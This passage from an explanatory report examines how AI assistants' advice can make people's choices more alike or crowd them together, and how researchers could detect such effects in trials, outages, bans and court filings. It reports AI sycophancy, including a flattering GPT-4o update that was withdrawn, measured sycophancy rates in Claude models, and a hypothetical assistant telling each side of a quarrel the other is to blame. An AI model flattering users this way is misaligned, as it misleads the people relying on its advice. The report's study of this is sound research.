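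| | Two people give the same answer | Two copies of a model give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Matching pays | 31% | 72% |
| Differing pays | 4% | 27% |

The models responded to the incentive, and their written reasoning often included the right strategy of choosing something obscure. But copies of the same model tended to choose the same obscure thing. Pairing different models reduced agreement, but not to the human level. Telling models to write a long list and pick from it at random also reduced it.

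Models varied widely in how often two copies made the same choice when different choices led to a better outcome. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so 11% of the time, and two copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. The researchers tested the models in November 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Even a small rise in agreement can cause severe crowding. In the ten towns, if everyone chooses at random, any two people have a 10% chance of picking the same town. When 300 people follow the tip, that chance rises only to 18%, but the number of people without a place rises from 38 to 270. In a theoretical hiring example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms' AI agents can each study either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If both agents study the same source, 69% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 73% if they study different sources.

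Agreement helps when people need to make the same choice, such as where to go to find each other in a city when they have no phones. The models' 72% is then an advantage over the human 31%.

Assistants may also converge on the same choices because they can look up what others have chosen. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) used 13 models to simulate listeners who recommended songs from their lyrics, with or without a running count of earlier recommendations. Seeing the counts shifted the models' choices away from what they recommended independently. The shift was about nine times as large as in a well-known experiment with people when songs were in random order, and about four times as large when the most popular songs were listed first. More capable models generally herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level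 when popular songs came first. The comparison is rough because people had heard the music, while the models only read the lyrics.

### When prices and capacity push back

Songs don't run out or get more expensive as they become popular, but many other things do. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market to find out whether scarcity and rising prices undo the crowding. Fifty AI agents, each acting for a company with goods to send, chose among 20 haulage firms every day for 30 days. Most runs used a small GPT model, and others used Claude or Gemini.

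Each agent saw a list of hauliers with their prices, customer ratings and total capacity, then named its top three. Its load went to the first of the three with room left that day. Hauliers that had to turn work away raised their prices, and those with spare capacity lowered them. Together, the hauliers could carry about 30% more than the expected demand.

On the first day, the most popular haulier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. The three companies' models all had the same favourite when given the same set of hauliers. The top three hauliers together received 79% of first choices on average.

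This concentration fell over the next week, and the top three's share settled at about 42%, compared with 18% under random choice. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices dropped from 74% to about 12% as its price climbed to the maximum the simulation allowed. Slowing the price changes delayed the decline but led to the same result, so the capacity limit was the main reason choices spread out, and prices determined how quickly. The correction raised average prices from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the benefit left over for the companies sending goods.

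The number of hauliers on the list also affected how much of the concentration lasted among GPT agents. The top three's final share was 26% to 31% when these agents chose from lists of up to ten hauliers, but 43% when the list included all 20. With Claude agents, the share stayed between 25% and 31% whatever the length of the list. Showing the hauliers' true reliability instead of customer ratings made no detectable difference, though reliability had no effect on deliveries in this simulation. Showing how popular each haulier was also made no detectable difference, perhaps because prices and full lorries mattered more than they could in the song experiment.

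Showing how much room each haulier had left that day worked much better. It cut the top three's share from 46% to 29% and doubled the companies' benefit by preventing the pile-up. An assistant advising the thousand job-seekers could use a count of remaining openings in the same way. Splitting the agents among the three companies' models had no clear effect, although five runs may have been too few to detect a modest one.

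The simulation probably overstates the first day's crowding, since all 50 agents had nearly identical instructions. Its market also responded unusually quickly, because a haulier turns work away within the day. A person who moves to a crowded town may take months to discover the crowding, and a course that is full this year may not admit anyone else until next year. Share prices would respond much faster, but the savings simulation left this out by holding returns fixed.

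### Who deserves help?

People also affect one another through reputation. Someone might ask an assistant whether a colleague was wrong to refuse a favour, then use the answer to decide whether to help that colleague next time. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) studied what would happen if a whole society adopted such verdicts.

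The researchers first gave 21 models 43,200 short stories in which one person either gave something up to help another or refused to help. Each story specified whether the model already considered the person in need good or bad, and the model had to judge the potential helper as good or bad. The researchers used the answers to calculate four probabilities for each model: how often it approved of helping a good person, refusing a good person, helping a bad person and refusing a bad person.

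Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing to help them. They differed on how to treat bad people, and that difference mattered a great deal.

The researchers put these probabilities into a simulation of 100 people who repeatedly decided whether to give up 1 unit so that someone else would gain 5. Each person always helped, never helped or helped only those with a good reputation. After every decision, onlookers used the model's probabilities to update the reputation of the person who made it. People tended to copy whichever strategy was earning more. The table shows the average cooperation, on a scale from 0 to 1, under each of four possible rules for judging a person who deals with someone who has a bad reputation.

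| Rule | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Under image scoring, people who refuse to help a cheat get a bad reputation, so they lose help from others. Simple standing and stern judging both remove that penalty, but stern judging also penalises people who keep helping cheats. Under shunning, anyone who deals with a person of bad reputation gets one too, so bad reputations spread.

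Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, which corresponds to cooperation of about 0.5 to 0.75. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Two assistants could therefore agree about every case involving good people, differ only on whether it is acceptable to refuse to help a bad one, and still lead to societies with quite different levels of cooperation.

The models ranked differently when people formed private opinions of each other instead of sharing one opinion of each person. Llama 3.3 70B's rule had given the best result of the models compared when opinions were shared, but it produced almost no cooperation when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image scoring, still produced moderate cooperation. A sycophantic assistant might make such differences of opinion more common. If it tells each side of a quarrel that the other is to blame,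 the same person gets a good reputation with some people and a bad one with others.

The models' judgements are real data, but the effect on cooperation comes from a simulation in which everyone fully adopts the model's judgements. Pires and colleagues did not measure whether people who consult an assistant become more or less willing to help. The models they tested are also old, and judgements differed between versions from the same company.

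### When advice shapes the next assistant

People's choices can also affect others through the assistant itself. If an assistant changes how people write and what they decide, and a company trains the next version on their text, the new version can pick up the old one's tendencies. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses this loop for writing style, using mathematics and simulations on synthetic data.

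In the long run, each writer settles on a weighted average of their own preferred style and the assistant's, as in the model of shared advice when everyone hears the same answer. The weight on the assistant's style measures how strongly the writer conforms.

If the company never retrains the assistant, its style stays fixed and everyone's writing ends up closer to it. If the company keeps retraining one shared assistant on what people write, the assistant's style moves. When everybody conforms equally, that style ends at the average of people's own preferences, so the assistant's original lean disappears. The differences between writers still end up as small as with the fixed assistant.

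When some people conform more than others, the assistant ends up closest to the preferences of those who conform least. Suppose half the population wants 80% of their letters to be blunt and the other half wants only 20%. The first half gives the assistant's style a weight of 0.2 and the second half a weight of 0.8. After enough retraining, the assistant writes bluntly 68% of the time, although the average preference is 50%. The half that wanted 20% ends up at 58%, while the half that wanted 80% drops only to 78%.

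Something similar could happen with advice. If confident people who favour quitting ignore the assistant and write about their choices, while hesitant people follow it, later versions could lean towards quitting even if the first one didn't. But in the model, people's own preferences never change. If everyone instead fully adopted the assistant's view, nothing would pull the assistant back towards what people originally wanted, and part of its initial lean could become permanent.

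Personalised assistants can preserve more variety. In the model, each person's assistant learns partly from that person and partly from everyone, and people can settle into lasting differences. The benefit depends on how much each assistant learns from its own user. If it learns only from the whole population, it gets the same updates as all the others, even if it carries the user's name.

Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how much to conform. Writers gain from sounding clear and fluent but ignore the value their distinctiveness has for others, so they may conform more than is best for the group. Similarly, in the ten towns, each person who follows the tip ignores that they may take a place from someone else.

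Castro and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result about retraining, also in theory. In their model, the assistant learns from past output how much people's tastes vary. If people accept its default, their output varies less than their tastes do. The next version therefore underestimates how much tastes vary and is harder to steer towards an unusual request. More people then give up and accept the default, which makes the following version narrower still. Castro and colleagues call this a "death spiral".

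Users can slow the spiral by explaining more or by doing the work themselves. In some versions of the model, variety falls, recovers when enough people stop using the assistant, and then falls again. Thejaswi and colleagues' model has no such spiral, because a retrained assistant is just as easy to resist as the old one.

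## How an effect on a whole population could be detected

Most of the evidence that advice to one person affects other people comes from models and simulations. Effects on real populations are harder to detect, because an effect that changes tens of thousands of lives can still be too small to notice in official statistics.

### Why national totals hide the effect

Suppose that 10 million Americans consider quitting their jobs in a given year and 30% of them ask an assistant. It recommends leaving 5 percentage points more often than the advisers they would otherwise have consulted. Hearing "go" instead of "stay" makes a person 25 points more likely to quit. The number of extra resignations is then

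10,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 37,500

All four inputs are invented, and the 25-point figure may be far too high. In Levitt's study, a coin toss made people only 5.9 points more likely to quit a job. An effect of that size would give about 8,900 extra resignations.

Americans quit jobs 38.0 million times in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), so an effect of 37,500 quits would be about 0.1% of the total. The bureau estimates that total from a survey of employers, and its *Median standard errors for 2025 by industry and census region* gives 96,555 as the typical standard error for one month's quits. If the errors in different months were independent, the standard error for a year would be √12 times as large, or about 334,000, which is nine times the effect. The true standard error is probably higher, because the survey returns to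 many of the same employers.

Monthly figures are no better for detecting the effect, which would add about 3,100 quits a month. In the bureau's *Quits estimated rate and level changes between August 2026 and September 2026*, a change had to be at least 255,000 to be statistically significant. The bureau also revised its figure for September 2025 by 138,000.

Even a perfect count of quits wouldn't be enough to detect the effect. Annual quits fell by 1.3 million between 2024 and 2025, about 35 times the size of the effect, and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without AI assistants.

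The effect is easier to see among the 3 million people who asked, where 37,500 extra resignations raise the resignation rate by 1.25 percentage points. Researchers could also measure each part of the calculation separately and multiply the results. They could use chat logs to count the people who ask, audits with a human comparison group to measure how far the advice leans, and experiments to measure how hearing "go" affects decisions. But this estimate would leave out any effect on people who never asked.

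### Randomly assigning an advice style

A company could give a random half of its users a more encouraging version of its assistant, then ask all its users six months later whether they had quit their jobs. Because the halves would be chosen at random, a difference in resignations too large to be luck would have to come from the advice.

To detect a rise in the share who resign from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

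n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 20% to 20.5%,

n = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.163) / 0.005² ≈ 101,000

A rise of this size would occur if users of the encouraging version heard "go" 2 percentage points more often and hearing it still raised quitting by 25 points. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people, or about 400,000 per group.

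Only the largest companies could find so many people. Anthropic's sample of about 639,000 users contained about 9,800 conversations about careers, or about 1.5 for every 100 users. At that rate, a company would need to search the conversations of about 13 million users to find 200,000 people with a career question, not all of whom would be thinking of quitting.

The trial has to be this large because two styles give most people the same advice. If researchers randomised the answer itself, telling some undecided people "go" and others "stay", they would need only about 50 people per group to detect a rise from 20% to 45%, and about 800 to detect an effect as small as the coin's 5.9 points. Such a trial would measure the effect of being told "go", but not how often an assistant gives that advice.

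Missing replies could easily produce a false result. Suppose that 20% of people in each group resign and that the survey's response rate is 50%, except among people who resigned after talking to the encouraging version. Their response rate is 51.6%, perhaps because they are proud of having left. The survey would then show that 20.5% of that group resigned and 20% of the other, which is exactly the difference the trial was designed to detect. Using payroll or tax records instead would avoid this problem.

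A trial of two styles also can't compare the assistant's advice with a friend's. That would require a third group with no assistant, and many of its members would probably use a different assistant instead.

### Telling the patterns apart

A uniform tilt and exaggeration can both raise the number of resignations, so a count can't distinguish them. The variance adds no information, because for a yes-or-no outcome it is always p(1 − p), where p is the share who resign.

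Researchers would therefore need to ask people how strongly they lean towards leaving, on a scale, before and after the advice. In the model of shared advice, the final lean y depends on the first lean x as follows:

y = m + wb + (1 + wk)(x − m)

This is a straight line on a graph of y against x. Its height at the average view m shows how far the average has moved, and its slope shows whether people have become more or less alike. The table uses the values from the first worked examples. The last column gives the approximate number of people needed per group to detect the change in the average or the spread.

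| Advice | Average | Slope | Spread | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tilt for everyone | Moves by 0.1 | 1 | Unchanged | 1,570 |
| Same answer, at the average | Unchanged | 0.7 | 30% narrower | 60 |
| Exaggerated lean | Unchanged | 1.15 | 15% wider | 400 |

A comparison group without the assistant is essential because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. The slope of later answers on earlier ones would therefore usually fall below 1 even without advice.

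The small numbers in the last two rows apply only if the assistant treats everyone the same way. If it exaggerated people's leans in only 9% of conversations, the share in which Anthropic found sycophancy, the spread would widen by 1.4% and detecting it would take about 38,000 people per group. People may also change their stated lean without changing what they do.

### Assigning whole cities

A trial that randomises individuals can miss harm to people who never asked the assistant for advice. In the example of the ten towns, 700 job-seekers got no tip, but about 51 of them lost a place because they competed with people who got one. An ordinary trial would treat those 700 as an unaffected comparison group and so underestimate the harm.

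The company could instead give everyone in some cities one version of the assistant and everyone in other cities another version. People compete for jobs and flats mostly within their own city, so comparing whole cities would capture the direct effect and most of the knock-on effects.

This takes many more people, because residents of a city share an economy and their decisions are not independent. If each city has m participants and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same city, the required sample grows by a factor of

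1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ were only 0.001, cities' resignation rates would typically differ from the average by about 1.3 percentage points. With 10,000 participants per city, the factor would be 11, and each group would need about 1.1 million people in 112 cities. Adding more people per city would hardly help, since each group would still need at least 101 cities. Adjusting for each city's past resignation rate would reduce these numbers. Commuting and remote work would blur the comparison.

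The company could also vary the share of users who get the encouraging version, for instance 20% in some cities and 80% in others. Comparing the people who did not get it in the two groups of cities would then isolate its indirect effect on them.

Friends can also pass advice on. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) describes an experiment on 61 million Facebook users in which a single election-day message affected whether people voted. Messages showing which friends had voted worked better than plain reminders, and the effect spread to friends and friends of friends. Shirani and Bayati recreated the experiment with 20,000 simulated users. The simulation reproduced the spread between friends but not the size of the real effects, so simulations like this may help researchers design an experiment but can't replace one.

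Companies often release features country by country, which creates a rough version of regional assignment. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the comparison and found that access to the tool changed how people wrote petitions but not how the petitions fared. The study compared everyone who had access, whether or not they used the tool, with everyone who didn't, which avoids confusing the tool's effect with differences between people who choose to use AI and people who don't. But with only one comparison country, anything unusual in Australia during those weeks could look like an effect of the tool.

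### When a model changes overnight

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. An assistant used by hundreds of millions of people had therefore changed its advice style on a known date and then changed back.

With access to the logs, researchers could compare people who asked about quitting their jobs while the update was live with people who asked just before or after. If flattery leads people to resign, a larger share of the first group should have later left their jobs. A trend in the job market could also explain a rise, but it is unlikely to have reversed within the same week.

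The effect would still not show up in national statistics. In the resignation example, 3 million people a year ask the assistant, or about 33,000 in four days. If the update had made it say "go" 20 percentage points more often, about 1,600 more of them would have resigned, spread over the following months. But in a follow-up of individuals, the share who resigned would rise from 20% to 25%, a difference that could be detected with about 1,100 people per group.

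Replacing a model also produces a detectable effect because all its users' advice changes at once, whereas people's friends change their advice at different times. If ChatGPT's model were replaced on a Friday, and that weekend the decisions of its users in different cities and occupations shifted in the same direction while those of other assistants' users did not, the new model would be the most likely cause.

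The episode is still an imperfect experiment. News of the flattery spread quickly, so some people tried the update to test or mock it, and others may have discounted its advice. Someone who asked on the Saturday could also have talked to the restored version before resigning in June.

Most updates change other things along with the advice style. Anthropic measured half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6, but it warns that so much changes between models that it can't say how much its new training data contributed. Researchers who found a difference in users' lives after an update would have the same difficulty linking it to the advice style.

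OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small share of users before releasing it. By the company's account, the results looked good because those users liked the new version. The company was already assigning users at random, but it measured their approval rather than what they went on to do.

### Outages and bans

When an outage or a ban removes the assistant, people turn to whatever they would have used without it. Researchers can then compare decisions made with and without the assistant, which a trial of two advice styles doesn't allow.

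Outages are useful for studying decisions that people make within minutes, such as buying and selling shares. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared each stock's trading in five-minute periods during an outage with its trading at the same times of day on the previous five trading days.

Trading by individual investors fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that a fair number of them had been using it. Stocks also moved together less. The strongest common pattern across the market explained 11.4% of the variation in returns during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times. Signs of disagreement about individual stocks increased too. These changes would be expected if a shared adviser had been making people's choices less varied.

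The evidence is indirect, however, because He had no access to anyone's prompts or trading accounts and inferred disagreement from unusual trading volumes. The study has more than 1.5 million observations, but they come from only 21 outages, so unusual trading during a few of them could greatly affect the results. The fall in trading persisted when He left out days with company news or major economic announcements. If some investors switched to another assistant during the outages, the estimates would be too small.

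Another study, WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), reports that the direction of individual investors' trades began to follow an AI-derived measure of sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release. That alignment fell away during outages. An unrelated change in late 2022 could explain the first finding but not easily the second.

It is less clear whether investors moved in the right direction. One study of ChatGPT outages found that when ChatGPT was available, prices partly reversed after individuals sold, a sign that the sellers had overreacted. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) also used outages and found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run.

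An outage of an hour or two would reveal little about resignations, because most people would wait for the service to return. A ban lasts longer. Italy's data protection authority, for example, blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023, and Italians regained access late that month. Researchers used the ban to study the output of programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and got conflicting results.

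Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 in all. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, so losing ChatGPT seemed to help them. An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had reported a sizeable but brief fall in output. *Beyond Code* (2025) found an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity.

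Kreitmeir and Raschky used only four working days on either side of the ban, because Easter followed, and such a short window makes an effect harder to detect. Many Italians also got around the ban with tools that hide a user's location. If a fraction c of users keep their access, the measured effect is (1 − c) times the true one, so a 10% effect shows up as 6% if 40% of users evade the ban. GitHub Copilot, an AI programming tool, also stayed available throughout.

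Researchers would learn even less about AI advice in general from a ban on one assistant today, because users would move to a competitor. The ban would compare one company's assistant with another's, rather than with advice from a sister or a colleague. If both assistants leaned the same way, resignations wouldn't change even if AI advice had a large effect on them.

### Chat logs linked to later events

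People could also donate their chat histories and let researchers link them to later events in their lives. Denmark and other countries with detailed population registers already record when people change jobs, move or divorce.

Comparing people whom an assistant advised to leave their jobs with people it advised to stay would be misleading. An assistant is more likely to recommend leaving to someone who describes a bullying manager and has a year's savings, and that person is more likely to leave whatever the assistant says.

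A method from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, could help detect such an effect. A language model's replies are partly random, so two people who send nearly the same message may get different answers. Kireyev used this randomness to measure how users react to refusals, by comparing people the model refused with people who sent almost identical messages and got an answer. In about half of the cases he could measure precisely, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation.

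The same approach could work for advice. If an assistant sometimes says "go" and sometimes "stay" to people who describe the same situation, that random variation can replace Levitt's coin toss, so researchers don't have to run an experiment. Kireyev puts the cost of labelling the replies at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

However, Kireyev's study measured only whether the user sent another message, which is very different from leaving a job. Near-identical messages are common for short, standard questions but rare for detailed accounts of someone's life. A small difference in wording that the researchers miss could influence both the reply and the decision. The method also works only where the model gives different advice in response to near-identical messages. If an assistant told everyone to leave their job, its advice would be completely one-sided, but researchers would have no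 users who received different advice for comparison.

People who donate their chat logs are also unlikely to be typical. In the study of how people ask assistants for decisions, only 52 of the 932 people who started the survey were included in the analysis of chat histories. People who won't share their logs may be the ones who discussed the most serious decisions.

### Traces in court filings

If an assistant influences people, some of its wording or reasoning may turn up in what they write later, such as resignation letters and complaints. So far, court filings are the best place to look, because they are public and dated, and they go back decades.

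More Americans are going to court without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that self-represented cases made up about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, for two decades and then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports a similar rise among plaintiffs alone, from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it.

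Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners as a comparison group. Within each of 89 court districts, they compared the change in other civil cases with the change in prisoners' petitions. A new filing fee or a change in how clerks record cases should affect both. By 2025, self-representation outside prison had risen by 6.6 points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends.

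Most of that increase came in the last year, with estimates of 0.3 points for 2023, 1.5 for 2024 and 6.6 for 2025. This fits the growing use of AI, but Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of Shah and Levy's paper, points to other causes. Household debt had been growing since 2021, and in 2025 the federal government cut back the agencies that bring consumer and civil rights cases on people's behalf. The comparison with prisoners doesn't rule these out, because prisoners are much less exposed to either. In addition, about 90% of prisoners' petitions were already filed without a lawyer at the start, so that share had little room to rise.

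Other details also suggest that AI is a cause. Self-representation rose most in several kinds of case where people have to write a complaint from scratch. In civil rights cases, it rose from an average of 26% to 38%. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where people fill in a one-page form and lawyers may not appear. Georgetown Law objects that the simpler kinds of case are also those that poorer people bring. But Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fees waived because of low income fell from 42% to 36%, which would be unexpected if poverty had driven the surge.

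The wording of the complaints shows that people are using AI to write them. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before AI chatbots arrived, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law notes that the accuracy test cited in the paper didn't cover legal writing and that such tools often misjudge people writing in a second language. If either problem were serious, though, the detector should have flagged more of the older complaints too. It is more likely to err by missing AI text that people have reworded.

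Cohen-Sasson used three simpler signs of AI writing: sentences of even length, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots favour. In the two large case categories he examined, the share of self-represented complaints with a high combined score rose by 9.8 percentage points. About a third of all self-represented filings since ChatGPT's release are in excess of what the earlier rate would have produced (5.6 of 16.9 points). Complaints that visibly resemble AI writing therefore probably can't account for the whole rise in filings, even if nobody would have filed any of them without AI.

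None of this shows that an assistant advised anyone to sue. Many people may have decided to sue first and then asked for help with the paperwork. In Zhang and colleagues' theoretical model, AI increases self-representation by making complaints easier to write, without giving any advice. Judges dismissed 61% of the completed free-form cases with AI-like wording and 54% of the others. This gap could arise because an assistant encouraged weak claims, or because people with weak claims were more likely to use AI. Shah and Levy, and also Cohen-Sasson, say that their studies don't establish cause and effect.

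The decisions themselves would provide more convincing evidence. Suppose an assistant tells people to save six months' pay before resigning. If the advice affects their decisions, resignations should bunch among people whose savings have just passed that amount, much as programmers' random seeds bunched at 42. If a new version recommends three months and the bunch moves to three, the economy would be an unlikely explanation.

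### Who could run these studies

AI companies have the conversations and decide which version of an assistant each user gets, while employers, tax offices and courts know what people did afterwards. Finding the effect requires both kinds of information, but usually no single organization has them.

Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts alone can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and suggests interviewing people some time after they received guidance. Interviews could establish what people did, but without a comparison group, researchers would have to rely on people's own guesses about what they would have done otherwise.

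Protecting privacy makes it harder to link conversations to tax records, because doing so requires knowing whose conversation it is. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, staff manually checked only conversations that users had given permission to review. A national statistics office could match conversations to tax records under a coded identifier and release only totals for each group, which would be enough for a trial with 100,000 people per group. But a leak could be disastrous, because these conversations cover affairs, illnesses and domestic violence. They also describe partners and managers who never agreed to take part.

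Outside researchers can use outages, bans and public records without a company's help, but they can't assign different advice styles to users. Most businesses that build products on another company's model can't either, and as Kireyev points out, they can't adjust how often the model refuses requests. So the most informative experiments are open mainly to the companies whose products might cause harm, and those companies might not want to publish evidence of that harm.

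Randomising life advice also raises an ethical problem. If the encouraging version raises resignations from 20% to 20.5%, a trial with 101,000 people in each group would cause about 500 people to leave jobs they would otherwise have kept. Some would regret it and be unable to go back. But running a trial first would expose far fewer people to this risk than giving that version to all 3 million people who ask in a year, which would cause 15,000 extra resignations. Companies already change their assistants for everyone without measuring the effect on resignations.

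That argument works only if the company could reasonably offer either version to anyone. It would not justify telling a random half of people with chest pain to wait, or a random half of people with violent partners to stay. A trial could exclude such cases, stop early if one group was clearly doing worse, and follow up with anyone who seemed to be in trouble.

Consent is harder to arrange on this scale. Levitt's participants knew that a coin was advising them and chose to toss it. Facebook faced wide criticism in 2014 after researchers reported altering the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 people's feeds without asking them. A company could ask users in advance whether they would accept slightly different versions of its assistant, without saying which one they had. But if only 52 of every 932 people took part, as in the chat-history study, finding 202,000 participants would take about 3.6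 million invitations, and those who accepted might be unusually trusting of AI.

A trial that assigns whole cities is meant to find out whether advice harms people who never use the assistant, such as a job-seeker who loses a place to someone following its advice. Asking users isn't enough in such a trial, because the company has no way to ask these other people.

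## What the makers of assistants could change, and at what cost

A company that found its assistant was leading more people to resign couldn't solve the problem by making the assistant neutral, because every way of answering "Should I quit?" influences some people. An assistant that declines to choose may leave a nervous worker thinking that waiting is safest. One that lists options still affects which ones the worker considers.

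*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that learn about their users, treats asking a question, offering several options and committing to one option as separate strategies. When a user has signalled uncertainty, it counts committing to one option as overreach. Asking and offering options are both defensible in that case, and which is better depends on the user.

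Even an innocent question can steer someone. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models a user who doesn't yet know what each option is worth to them. The assistant's question divides the options into groups, and the user picks the group with the higher average appeal. Suppose keeping the same job is worth 6 to a worker, leaving the company 5 and moving to another department 1.

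| Question | Appeal of each answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want things to stay the same, or change?" | 6 against 3 (the average of 5 and 1) | Keeps the job |
| "Do you want to leave the company, or remain?" | 5 against 3.5 (the average of 6 and 1) | Leaves |

The worker chooses what looks best at the time and would have no reason to suspect the question. This power is smaller in reality than in the model, since most people know what staying in their job is like. Even in the model, no series of questions can lead a user to an option worth less to them than the average of all the options, so this worker will never end up in the other department.

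### Training an assistant to agree less

Reducing sycophancy addresses cases where an assistant exaggerates what each person is already inclined to do. Anthropic focused on relationship advice, which had the most sycophantic conversations. Its researchers identified the kinds of pushback that led to sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. They then built artificial training scenarios around them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they matched the behaviour Anthropic wants.

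The researchers then ran a stress test with real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. They gave the new model part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. This makes it harder for Claude to change course, because it tries to stay consistent within a conversation.

On this test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in conversations about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and less often on other subjects too. One user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

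Anthropic doesn't attribute the fall to the new scenarios, because it had no version trained without them. The test also used conversations that had already gone wrong, so the 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations may have fallen by more than half, or by less. Since Claude graded both the training replies and the test, any flattery it fails to recognise could have passed both times.

If the ordinary rate did halve, the 4,600 extra decisions per million people in the earlier example would fall to about 2,300. But making an assistant less agreeable doesn't remove a tilt in its advice, and may expose one that its agreement had hidden. If the makers of the cautious and agreeable assistant in the invented audit removed only its agreement, it would recommend leaving 30% of the time instead of 48%, further from the human advisers' 50%.

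Training an assistant to contradict people instead would have its own drawback, since they may also ask it for more judgements and decisions than they would ask of a balanced one. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues analysed messages from a three-week trial in which 1,015 Americans used a flattering, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. People asked for a judgement or decision in 5.4% of their messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

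### Fitting the advice to the person

Personalisation addresses the case in which everyone gets the same answer. In the formula for shared advice, it moves k from −1 towards 0, so people keep more of their differences. But if the assistant learns someone's leanings and repeats them more strongly, k rises above 0 and those leanings become exaggerated. Personalised agents can also narrow the range of each person's choices, as they did in the Facebook study. Personalisation also may not make a cautious assistant less cautious, however much it knows about its user.

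The five-day Google DeepMind study, published in September 2026, is the most direct test of how personalised advice affects people over time. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three versions of a chatbot. One had no memory of earlier sessions, another received summaries of them, and the third had a profile based on a questionnaire that typically took 26 minutes. Each day, participants talked with the chatbot about a topic such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship.

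Participants noticed the personalisation, but it changed little else. The personalised groups felt no closer to their chatbots than the group whose chatbot remembered nothing. They also accepted no more impossible suggestions in a separate task and reported no more regret about what they had shared. All three groups came to see the chatbot as more useful and competent over the five days, so repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

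After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know its user too soon. That can't fully explain the result, because the version with a memory had no stored information on the first day. It differed only in its instructions, which may have changed how it gave advice. The gap later narrowed somewhat for the questionnaire group. In the British trial, by contrast, giving GPT-4o people's personal details made them about 4 points more likely to report following its advice.

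The study measured attitudes. It did not test whether people made different decisions or whether a whole group's decisions became more varied, so it leaves open whether personalisation prevents homogenisation.

Some researchers would prefer that assistants tailor their answers less, at least at first. Fortune (2025) quotes Cen, who worked on an MIT study of chatbots' answers about elections, as saying that "there is value in allowing for frictions". Cen suggests starting with a fairly generic answer and letting the conversation shape it. For someone thinking of quitting a job, that could mean a general account of the risks followed by questions about savings and family. This takes longer, and anyone who stops reading after the first reply gets only the same generic answer as everyone else.

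### Making it easier to explain oneself

An assistant could make it easier for people to say what they want, instead of guessing. Castro and colleagues propose tools such as custom instructions and voice conversations, which let users convey more with the same effort. In their model, this helps both with a common answer and with a tilt. The table shows what happens if everybody uses the assistant and the weight on effort, λ, falls from 1 to 0.5.

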